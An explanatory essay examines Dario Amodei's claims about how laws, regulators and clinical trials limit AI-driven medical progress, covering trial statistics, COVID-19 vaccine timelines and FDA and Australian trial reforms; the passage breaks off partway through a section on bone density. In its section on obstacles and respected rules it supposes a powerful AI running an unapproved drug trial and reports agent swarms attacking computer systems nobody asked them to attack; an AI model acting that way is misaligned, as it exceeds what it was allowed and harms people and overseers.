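# Dario Amodei on human institutions as a limit to what AI can speed up

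## The essay and its idea of marginal returns to intelligence

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how advanced artificial intelligence could improve human life if its development goes well. His central prediction is that very capable AI will bring about in 5 to 10 years the biological and medical progress that human scientists would otherwise make in 50 to 100. He bases this prediction on a general account of what slows progress once intelligence is plentiful, including slow experiments, missing data, laws, regulators and people's habits. This account raises the questions of how far human institutions will hold back what AI could achieve and whether AI can help to change them.

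Amodei came to AI from biology. He holds a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and was a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford's medical school. His research included models of neural circuits, devices for recording from neurons, and a search for markers of cancer, according to the Hertz Foundation's profile *Dario Amodei*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he joined the field of AI in 2014 because he had become convinced that it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up biomedical research. He later worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

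He also has a commercial interest in the subject, so his estimates deserve the scrutiny that any seller's forecast would get. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes the company's own drug discovery programmes and its partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). In its prospectus, the company told investors that AI could "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, 2026). Amodei anticipated this difficulty in the 2024 essay, where he gave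 the risk of sounding like a propagandist as one reason he had written so little about AI's benefits.

### Powerful AI and two extremes

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to the more common "artificial general intelligence". He means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work on a task for days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its developers can run millions of copies, separately or in teams, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

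The period of 5 to 10 years begins only when such a system exists. In 2024 Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still described powerful AI as a future development, one that was likely if scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power) held for another year or two.

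Amodei rejects two extreme views of how fast a country of geniuses would change the world. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself in a near-instant "Singularity" and solve every scientific and practical problem within days or even seconds. He objects that building hardware and running biological experiments would still take time. The second is that data or society already limits the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems, some of them social, on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. This argument relies on intuition and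 leaves the size of the effect open. Amodei expects the truth to be a messy mixture of the two views that varies by task and field, and he proposes a framework for working it out.

### Planes, pilots and intelligence

Economists call labour, land and capital "factors of production". The marginal return to a factor is the extra output that a little more of it brings while the other factors stay the same. Amodei illustrates the idea with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 single-seat planes and 60 pilots, each of the next 40 recruits puts another plane in the air. After that, planes are the limiting factor, and another recruit adds nothing until the air force buys another plane.

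Amodei proposes treating intelligence in the same way, by asking of any task how much being smarter helps, on what timescale, and which other inputs run short when intelligence is abundant. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Cowen co-founded, quotes this passage. The framework helps explain why a very fast mind need not produce a very fast project. If a project takes four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments, an AI that cut the thinking time to nothing would still leave six years. Any further gain would have to come from running fewer or shorter experiments, or from running them in parallel.

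### Five limiting factors

Amodei lists five factors that limit or complement intelligence. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that intelligence cannot shorten. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have devised many ingenious theories but lack the accelerator measurements to choose between them, so a superintelligent physicist might do little better without a bigger accelerator.

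Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are close to unpredictable, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity. Small errors in such a system grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Physical laws are the strictest limit on his list, since no amount of intelligence can make something travel faster than light.

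The other factor, which Amodei calls "constraints from humans", covers people's willingness to change their habits, the behaviour of governments, and legal requirements such as the rules on clinical trials (tests of new treatments in people). He thinks many social arrangements are inefficient or actively harmful but hard to change within these limits. He names nuclear power, supersonic flight and "even elevators" as advances that work well technically but whose impact regulation or misplaced fear has substantially reduced.

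Amodei gives no detail on any of the three examples. He does not say which rules held elevators back, or how much cost contributed to supersonic flight's failure to spread. The examples illustrate the kind of limit he has in mind but do little to show how large it is. Calling the fear of nuclear accidents "misplaced" is also a judgement, and someone who thinks the fear reasonable would say the regulation worked as intended.

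Later in the essay, Amodei writes that individuals tend to adopt most health and consumer technologies eventually, even if they criticize them, while the technologies that society truly hampers, such as nuclear power, tend to be subject to collective political decisions. On this view, habit slows adoption less than law or government does. He still worries about people who opt out, as some do with vaccines, because those least able to make good decisions may refuse the tools that would help them make better ones.

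Human constraints are also one reason Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about biology. Corruption and weak institutions hold back growth in poor countries, and he thinks governments will not and should not hand their economic policy to an AI. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

### Obstacles and respected rules

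Amodei writes that many things "cannot be done without breaking laws, harming humans, or messing up society", and that an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match those of its users and society, would not want to do them. This wording combines two kinds of limit. Some are obstacles that no AI can overcome, whatever its goals, such as the time a cell culture needs to grow. Others are rules that an AI could break but an aligned one would choose to respect. For example, a powerful AI could presumably organise an unapproved drug trial by recruiting volunteers online and paying a laboratory to make the drug. The law prevents such a trial only to the extent that the AI, or the people in charge of it, obey the law or fear its enforcement.

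Habits and governments can limit both what an AI is able to do and what it can do ethically. An AI may fail to persuade a suspicious patient to accept a treatment that works. Coercing the patient might succeed, but Amodei rules it out as unethical. Similarly, an AI may have no argument that would persuade a legislature, and an aligned AI would not resort to deceit or threats.

The difference matters for the forecast because a law that AI respects need not weaken as AI improves. Greater intelligence gives an AI more ways around the law but no more right to use them. A legislature can still repeal a law, unlike a biological limit such as the growth rate of a cell. This part of the framework also depends on alignment, and Amodei acknowledges that an unaligned AI would return the discussion to AI's risks. Developers cannot yet take alignment for granted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei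 describes an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### The short run and the long run

Limits that are strict at first may loosen later. A bigger accelerator would give the physicists more data, and a new laboratory method might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn. Amodei suggests three ways around human constraints, all within ethical limits: improving the clinical trial system, helping to create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, and improving the science so that trials in people become cheaper or less necessary. He pictures intelligence as "heavily bottlenecked" by other factors at first. Over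 time it increasingly "routes around" them, though they never fully disappear and physical laws remain fixed.

"Routes around" covers different processes. An AI could direct much of the work of designing an accelerator, but creating a new jurisdiction requires a government's consent. Intelligence may therefore take much longer to route around some factors than others, and Amodei says the key question is how fast it all happens and in what order.

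Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. In a footnote, he grants that powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but he expects this to matter less than one might imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence diminish. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but factors other than intelligence would come to limit the pace of science outside AI. By September 2026, he was much more worried about self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and in November he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These later statements concern the growth of AI's capabilities and the resulting dangers. They don't contradict the footnote's claim, since a much smarter AI would still have to wait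 for cells to grow.

### From ten times the discoveries to a compressed century

Amodei holds that the main limits in biology are data, the speed of the physical world and intrinsic complexity, and that human constraints come in later, in clinical trials. He argues that powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells people or robots to run them, and invents new methods. He therefore disagrees with the many biologists who have concluded that AI can analyse their data better but cannot supply more or better data.

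Amodei's argument for a large speed-up begins with the claim that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. CRISPR lets scientists edit genes, and CAR-T therapy reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could have come earlier: biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects are often small ones that few people thought promising, so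 discoveries do not seem to depend on massive funding. And since many discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers can pursue them in parallel.

CRISPR is the most persuasive of these cases, because what was missing does seem to have been an idea. The point about repeat discoverers is weaker, since a scientist with one famous result also attracts more money and better students. Amodei also observes that a lack of support from other scientists often delays promising work for years, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. That delay is a human constraint that arose long before any clinical trial, and a more intelligent researcher would not necessarily have avoided it.

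Ten times the usual rate yields 50 years of progress in 5 years and 100 years in 10. This assumes that a tenfold rise in major discoveries speeds up all progress tenfold. Amodei supports this by asserting that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. If they drove only half of progress, and the other half continued at its old pace, the same rise would speed up progress overall by a factor of only 5.5 (half of ten plus half of one), yielding roughly 27 to 55 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

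Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries build on others and because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as high an average rate. The two positions are consistent if one distinguishes delay, the time that one line of work takes from start to finish, from throughput, the number of lines of work that finish each year. A therapy that needs four successive year-long rounds of experiments takes four years however many laboratories join in, but a thousand laboratories can develop a thousand therapies in that time. AI could therefore raise throughput enormously while shortening delay much less.

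Amodei uses the term "compressed 21st century" for the idea that, within a few years of powerful AI, biology and medicine would make all the progress they would otherwise have made in the whole century. He guesses that this would include eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He concedes that his list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. All of it assumes that new treatments can reach patients from the laboratory quickly enough. Amodei estimates that this would take about one year per drug, including clinical trials.

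## Why Amodei thinks clinical trials could take about a year

One year per drug would be very fast. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people. An ethics board also reviews the plan. Phase I trials give the drug to a few people, mainly to check its safety and find a dose. Phase II trials look for signs of benefit in more patients. Phase III trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, assigned to each group at random. The company then submits the results to the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale. Ruxandra Teslo, who holds a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026)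 that the sequence usually takes years and that about 90% of the drugs that enter it fail.

### The argument

Amodei thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary delay to trials, but he attributes much of their slowness to the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug, Amodei writes, extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, and Alzheimer's drugs are similar. Researchers need huge studies to detect so small a benefit, and regulators then have to weigh it against real harm. His reasoning has five steps:

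1. Much of the slowness of trials comes from measuring drugs that barely work.
2. Powerful AI will design drugs with larger effects.
3. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial and wins approval faster.
4. A new drug could therefore go from start to finish in about a year.
5. Better animal and cell models, or simulations, will predict more accurately what happens in people, so developers will need fewer repeat trials.

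The Manhattan Institute's *Slow, Costly Clinical Trials Drag Down Biomedical Breakthroughs* gives some independent support to the view that weak drugs make trials longer. It explains that new medicines compete with many existing ones, and that showing a small improvement over a treatment that already works takes more patients. It also attributes longer trials to medicine's increasing focus on chronic diseases. The same brief describes the British RECOVERY trial, which tested ten treatments for COVID-19 in 48,000 patients at about $500 per patient. The median for trials from 2015 to 2017 was about $41,000 per patient. Four of the treatments reduced deaths among the sickest patients, and six had no meaningful benefit. A pandemic makes recruitment unusually easy, but the difference in cost suggests that the way sponsors and regulators run trials accounts for much of the burden, regardless of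 how strong the drug is.

Amodei thinks AI would multiply major discoveries such as CAR-T therapy, which he says has largely cured some types of leukaemia. He infers from this that AI will design drugs with larger effects, and he gives no separate argument for it. In a February 2026 interview, he again contrasted today's "drugs that barely work" with future ones whose safety and efficacy would be "really crisp and clear".

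### How much a larger effect helps

Many Phase III trials count events, such as deaths, heart attacks or relapses, and end when enough of them have occurred. The hazard ratio (HR) is the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones, so a drug that cuts the rate by 20% has a hazard ratio of 0.8. For a trial with two groups of equal size, statisticians commonly use this formula:

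events needed = 4(z_α/2 + z_β)² / (ln HR)²

The two z values depend on how much certainty the researchers want. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect where none exists, which makes the first value 1.96. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size (the trial's "power"), which makes the second 0.84. The top of the fraction is then about 31.4. For a drug that cuts events by 20%, the natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, its square is about 0.05, and the trial needs about 631 events.

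The table repeats the calculation for other effect sizes. The figures in its last column apply if 1% of untreated patients have an event each year. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

| Cut in event rate | Events needed | Patient-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,829 | about 298,000 |
| 20% | 631 | about 70,000 |
| 50% | 66 | about 8,800 |
| 80% | 13 | about 2,200 |

Amodei is therefore right that large effects allow much smaller trials. Testing a drug that halves the event rate takes roughly a tenth as many events, and an eighth as many patient-years, as testing one that cuts it by 20%. The formula is approximate and becomes unreliable when events are very few, but larger effects still allow smaller trials.

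His claim about faster approval is less secure. He mentions the FDA's accelerated approval track, but a drug qualifies for it through a surrogate endpoint, an early marker such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for the outcome patients care about, and the drug may have only a small effect on that outcome. Companies have used the track heavily for cancer drugs, and a Manhattan Institute brief cites the oncologist Vinay Prasad's finding that they only occasionally carry out the confirmatory studies required afterwards. The brief concludes that many cancer drugs of doubtful value have reached the market this way. The record is better outside cancer, where 75% of the drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2017 later won regular approval, and the track brought approval forward by about four and a half years.

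Teslo describes a mechanism that fits Amodei's claim more closely. Researchers can stop a trial early if an interim analysis shows an overwhelming benefit, and the drug may then qualify for quicker review. She adds that this is not a general solution to long development times.

### What a strong drug still has to wait for

A trial can reach 8,800 patient-years by following 8,800 people for one year or 4,400 people for two. Recruiting them takes additional time. If 10% of untreated patients had an event each year, the same drug would need only 880 patient-years. The one-year estimate depends on how common the event is and how well the drug works.

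Even a trial of a perfect drug would need some events in the untreated group to show that the drug works. Six would be enough if none occurred among treated patients, because the chance that six events would all fall in the same group by luck is about 3%. At a rate of 1% a year, six events would take about 600 patient-years in the untreated group on average, or 1,200 in the whole trial.

Safety sets a separate minimum for the number of participants. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in 1 of every 1,000 people. The chance that none of 3,000 treated people has it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Researchers who see no case among 3,000 people can therefore be about 95% confident that the side effect is rarer than 1 in 1,000. A very effective drug needs just as many people for this check, so safety may replace benefit as the limiting factor. A one-year trial also cannot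 reveal a harm that takes two years to appear, however many people take part.

A large benefit can justify accepting more uncertainty. If a drug cured most patients with a fatal cancer, they would reasonably take it before anyone had ruled out a 1-in-1,000 side effect. Healthy people would have less reason to take a preventive drug that early.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei cites the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines as an example of speed, saying they "were approved in 9 months" and "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months".

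The nine-month figure is correct whether counted from the pandemic declaration or from the first human dose of Moderna's vaccine. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December. Moderna gave its first human dose on 16 March, according to Gigafact, and POZ reported that its vaccine was authorised a week after Pfizer's. Moderna had finalised the design on 13 January, about eleven months before authorisation. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence only two days before that, so a more intelligent designer could have saved at most two days.

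The word "approved" is less accurate, because the December decision was an emergency use authorisation, which the FDA said at the time "is different than an FDA approval". The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine on 23 August 2021, more than 17 months after the pandemic was declared. By then it had at least six months of follow-up data on about 12,000 recipients, and it put the vaccine's effectiveness at 91%, down from 95% in December. Surveillance after the authorisation had also revealed a higher risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), especially in males aged 12 to 17.

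The FDA's review took only three weeks of the nine months, starting when Pfizer applied on 20 November. Britain's regulator authorised the vaccine on 2 December, according to Pfizer's *About Our Landmark Trial*, nine days before the FDA did. The trials took much longer. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech tested candidate vaccines in 60 people in Germany and 90 in the United States before they began a combined Phase II and III trial of about 44,000. Moderna's Phase III trial began on 27 July, according to NIH's *Phase 3 clinical trial of investigational vaccine for COVID-19 begins* (2020), and ran for almost five months before its vaccine was available under emergency rules.

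These large trials had to wait for several things, including enough cases of COVID-19. Pfizer (2020) explained in a briefing for the FDA's advisers that its final analysis of efficacy required at least 164 cases. By the formula above, that is enough to detect the effect of a vaccine that prevents only about 35% of cases. The trial found 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an effect so large that far fewer cases would have shown that the vaccine worked.

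The FDA also wanted a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose (Krause and Gruber, 2020, *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*). According to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), this was meant to catch adverse reactions that appear weeks after vaccination, and the agency also asked for at least five severe cases in the placebo group. It wanted companies to follow "well over 3,000" vaccinated people for serious side effects, according to TechTarget's *FDA Issues Guidance for Emergency Use of COVID-19 Vaccines*. That number is close to the figure from the 1-in-1,000 calculation.

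Amodei does not explain his figure of two months, which is hard to reconcile with these requirements. The two Pfizer doses were three weeks apart, so two months of follow-up after the second dose would have taken almost three months even if every participant had received the first dose on the same day. Two months after the pandemic was declared, in mid-May 2020, Moderna's Phase III trial was still about ten weeks from starting. The FDA would have had to decide at that point from animal studies and early results from a small number of volunteers.

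There is a case for moving faster than nine months. More than 1.3 million people had died of COVID-19 by 19 November, and in Pfizer's trial the vaccine group began to have fewer cases than the placebo group about two weeks after the first dose. But deciding earlier would have meant accepting more uncertainty about safety and how long protection would last. Whether to accept that uncertainty is a judgement about risk, which the vaccine's large effect does not settle.

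The vaccines also had advantages that most new drugs lack. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in *COVID-19* (2020) that developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that supported the vaccines, shortened the process by running key steps at the same time. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies. Developers also already knew to target the spike protein, because research on the related SARS and MERS viruses had shown that antibodies to it could block infection.

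The pandemic also produced cases quickly. Of the 18,325 people in the placebo group whom the FDA analysed, 162 (about 0.9%) fell ill over roughly two months. If 1% of people developed a disease each year, a group of that size would take most of a year to produce as many cases.

### Teslo's critique

Teslo wrote her essay in response to Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's published transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied that he had made the same point in 2024, when he said trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then said "suppose it takes a year". Teslo's quotation merges the two men's remarks and attributes the year to Amodei. The mistake has little effect on her argument, because Amodei had already given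 the figure of about one year in his 2024 essay.

Teslo mainly objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI may raise the share of drugs that work above today's 10%. But researchers must still recruit perhaps 1,000 patients at 10 sites, satisfy unclear regulatory requirements and ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states. Patients' bodies also need time to process the drug, and any side effects take time to appear. She compares the problem to London's housing shortage, which persists even though builders have known for centuries how to build homes.

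The distinction is useful, but Amodei's argument depends mainly on effect size, which differs from both the chance of success and the speed of recruitment. A drug that is almost certain to work may still have only a small effect. A larger effect shortens a trial that counts events, so a trial's duration depends more on the drug than Teslo suggests. Her objection is strongest for recruitment, logistics and minimum follow-up, which take time however well the drug works.

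She also considers the reply that trials would become a formality if AI could design drugs that were almost certain to succeed. Large Phase III trials mainly validate a drug, but researchers use early trials to learn how it behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Most AI systems for drug development are trained mainly on data from cells and animals, which represent human biology imperfectly. To predict trial results with near-certainty, these systems would need much more data from people, and their predictions can improve only as fast as trials supply it.

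This is also a problem for Amodei's hope that better laboratory models will reduce the need for repeat trials. Powerful AI might learn more from each patient than today's systems do, but researchers would still have to check a new model against results in people before relying on it.

### A good model and a slow trial

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones and mainly affects women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it. When they remove a rat's ovaries, it loses bone much as women do after menopause, and its response to a drug predicts the human response well. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

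Teslo blames the cost of proving that a drug prevents fractures. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, and they depend on falls, age and other illnesses as well as on bone strength. A Phase III trial therefore typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

The example shows that an accurate laboratory model can prevent failures without shortening the successful trials. It is weaker evidence about drugs with very large effects. The typical trial involves 30,000 to 80,000 patient-years, and in the table, a 20% cut in a 1%-a-year event falls in that range. Osteoporosis trials measure improvement over existing treatment, and that improvement tends to be modest. If AI produced a drug that prevented half of the remaining fractures, the trial could be much smaller. Amodei's argument would then apply to osteoporosis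 too, although the trial would probably still take more than a year, including recruitment and safety follow-up.

Trial length also affects which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Shorter trials leave a company more years to sell the drug under patent. The study estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner would raise research investment by 7% to 23%. Teslo expects that if AI produces many good candidates while trials stay slow, companies will favour diseases with quick endpoints and neglect the others.

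### Is science the main shortage?

Prasad, a former FDA official, gives more weight to gaps in the science. In 2026 he responded to a *New York Times* article that blamed the shortage of cures on the bureaucracy around trials. He agrees that this bureaucracy matters and thinks the rules for early trials and for manufacturing are too burdensome, but he writes that "the number one problem remains: the science is lacking". Some diseases arise from genes so large and damaged that nobody can yet repair them. In others, drugs cannot reach their target, or the target also appears on healthy tissue. Researchers barely understand some diseases.

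His view partly supports Amodei's claim that weak drugs cause much of the trouble in trials. If researchers understood diseases better, they could presumably design drugs with larger effects, and those drugs would be easier to test. More intelligence could also plausibly help with the obstacles he lists.

Prasad is less encouraging about how soon AI could solve them. He argues that much published science is flawed or impossible to reproduce, so an AI that learns from it may produce confusion instead of insight. Amodei would answer that powerful AI will run its own experiments and will not depend on old data. That is reasonable, but repeating unreliable experiments takes laboratory time, and this would have to happen before the better drugs could be developed.

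### Which diseases fit

Amodei's one-year estimate is most plausible where patients get worse quickly without treatment and a good drug produces an obvious change. Examples include aggressive cancers, especially when existing treatments do little, and infections during a large outbreak, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed. The benefit of a therapy that restored sight to blind people would also be clear early, although researchers would still need to check whether it lasted.

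The estimate is much less plausible for drugs meant to prevent diseases that develop slowly. People might have to take an Alzheimer's drug years before their symptoms begin, and the trial would then have to continue until symptoms appeared in the untreated group. Trials of drugs to prevent fractures or heart attacks in people at low risk have the same problem, because most participants would not have one within a year even without treatment.

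Ageing fits worst of all, because a drug that slowed it would probably change death rates gradually, as treated people accumulated less damage than untreated ones. In the early years the two groups might look almost the same. Teslo writes that showing an effect on mortality or lasting health would mean following large numbers of people for decades. The main obstacle is not that deaths are rare, since they are common enough among older people. If 2% of an untreated group died each year, a trial of a drug that halved the death rate from the first day would need only about 4,400 patient-years.

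Amodei acknowledges that ageing "plays out over decades" and writes that research on it needs a faster way to learn from each attempt. He guesses that the most important requirement may be reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that would stay accurate even when researchers designed drugs to improve them. Researchers could then measure the biomarker after a few months instead of counting deaths after many years. But to trust such a biomarker, they would have to show that drugs which improve it also lead to longer or healthier lives, and at least some researchers would have to wait for that result.

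## Whether AI can help change the institutions that slow it

Biology accounts for part of the time a drug spends in testing, and the rest comes from rules, contracts and habits that people could change. Amodei proposed getting around these limits through better trials, new jurisdictions and better science. Regulators, companies and researchers have since made some progress on all three, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

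### AI tools at the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language-model tool that summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and writes code for databases. In July, some employees told CNN that it had cited studies that did not exist. Even if it made no errors, such a tool could shorten only the time reviewers spend on an application. A standard FDA review takes ten months, or six with a priority voucher, according to the FDA's budget request for 2027. Amodei estimates that a drug takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory pipeline, so an instant review would save about a ninth of that time compared with a standard one.

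Such tools could do more to increase throughput. Suppose the FDA can review 100 applications a year and companies using AI submit 150. The backlog grows by 50 a year, and after four years a new application waits two years for its review to begin. If AI cut the work per application by a third, the same staff could review all 150. The FDA now has fewer people for this work. The budget request shows 6,952 full-time posts in its human drugs programme, down from 8,057 in 2025.

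The FDA's 2026 AI pilot concerns drug companies' use of AI in early trials. In *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), officials asked how AI might help companies recruit patients, choose doses, monitor safety and decide sooner whether to move from Phase I to Phase II, and how to measure any improvement. An industry group replied that it was unclear whether the FDA mainly wanted to promote AI or to advance "real-time" trials (RAPS, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early phase clinical trials*). In two real-time trials already arranged with companies including Amgen, reviewers can see safety signals as they occur (RAPS, *FDA announces efforts to advance real time clinical trials*). These efforts could save time, but they don't change what the law requires a company to prove.

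### Australia's notification scheme

In the United States, a company asks to begin testing a drug in people by filing an investigational new drug application (IND), which can run to thousands of pages. The company may start after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. In Australia, a company can notify the national regulator, which does not evaluate the proposal at that stage. An independent ethics committee reviews the science and the ethics together.

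*Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), by IFP, a think tank that favours faster trials, estimates that a drug takes about 26.5 months to go from selection to first human dose in the United States and 19 months in Australia. The estimates rest largely on interviews with people in the industry because little public information exists.

Most of the difference comes from manufacturing work that companies do before they file, and little from the FDA's 30-day review. Some companies collect more than six months of data on a drug's stability, although the FDA recommends only enough to cover the planned trial, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from HHS, the FDA's parent department. They do the extra work because the requirements are vague and a mistake could delay the trial. After filing, companies often wait for hospital ethics boards that will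 not start until the FDA has finished, and they negotiate a separate contract with each hospital. Congressman Jake Auchincloss said each academic medical centre had become a "mini FDA", according to the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026).

AI could tell a company which tests the FDA actually requires and draft the application. But drafting takes only a few weeks once the data are ready, and a company may still run unnecessary tests rather than risk an FDA hold. Australia solved the contract problem by requiring every site to use a common agreement, which depended more on authority than on intelligence.

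In its budget request, the FDA asked Congress to create a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway". Despite the name, the proposal describes an optional "Expedited IND" for certain Phase I trials and does not mention the FDA giving up its review. Existing data and validated alternatives to animal tests could meet the requirements. The proposal would change the evidence a company needs more than Australia's scheme does, but it could take years to implement, according to BioCentury's *FDA proposing pathway to cut time to first-in-human trials* (2026).

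The FDA is starting a pilot that needs no new law. Outside bodies such as academic medical centres will advise companies on their applications, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives. The FDA (2026) announced the final design on 15 September. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported that submissions would start in 2027, so there are no results yet.

| | Ordinary US route | Expedited IND pilot | Australian notification |
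|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the science | FDA | Outside bodies advise, FDA decides | Ethics committee |
| When ethics review happens | Often after the FDA's review | Alongside it, where possible | Together with the scientific review |
| Manufacturing law for Phase I | Commercial standards apply, with some flexibility | Same as the ordinary route | Exempt from those standards |

IFP warns that the outside advisers could become an extra layer of review. It argues that Congress would have to change the law before the FDA could rely on the advisers' judgement instead of its own, and that Phase I trials also need a legal exemption from commercial manufacturing standards. A House committee has encouraged a pilot closer to the Australian model, according to The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off*.

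Saving 7.5 months would shorten a process of seven to eight years only modestly, but it would matter more to a small company's budget. At $2 million a month, which IFP gives as typical spending, the company would save $15 million. More companies could then afford to test a drug in people, but the successful drugs would still face Phases II and III. For those phases, HHS points to new draft guidance explaining when one rigorous trial, with confirmatory evidence, can be enough for approval. Dropping a second large trial saves more money than time if the company would have run both at once.

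IFP also reports that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of worse safety. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because serious harm is rare in early trials and a small difference would be hard to detect.

### Places with lighter rules

Australia shows that companies will move trials to a place where they can start sooner. North American biotech companies sponsor 42% of its Phase I cancer trials, according to IFP. Lower costs also attract companies. Trials in Australia cost about 28% less than in the US before tax incentives, and companies without revenue can claim a 43.5% rebate on research spending. If the rebate covered the whole cost, a trial would cost about 41% of the American price, and slightly more of the saving would come from the subsidy than from the lower initial cost.

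Newer jurisdictions have produced less evidence. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics offer drugs that have completed Phase I but lack FDA approval. This gives patients access, but a clinic that treats paying customers without a comparison group learns little about whether a drug works. The start-up Minicircle tested a gene therapy on a small scale in Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras with its own regulations. Honduras repealed the law that allowed such zones in 2022, and its supreme court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024.

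An AI could draft an excellent legal code for a new zone, but the zone would last only as long as the host government accepted it. A company would still need approval from the FDA or its European counterpart to sell a drug in the largest markets. Lighter rules elsewhere can therefore speed up early learning about a drug more easily than its final approval.

### Twelve years to accept bone density

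The most direct way to shorten a trial is to use a surrogate endpoint. For osteoporosis drugs, bone density seems an obvious substitute for fractures because it is much quicker to measure and weak bones break more easily.

Regulators had good reason to hesitate, because a treatment could raise bone density without making bones stronger. *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis* (Riggs et al., 1990) found that fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% over four years but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and fractures elsewhere became more common.

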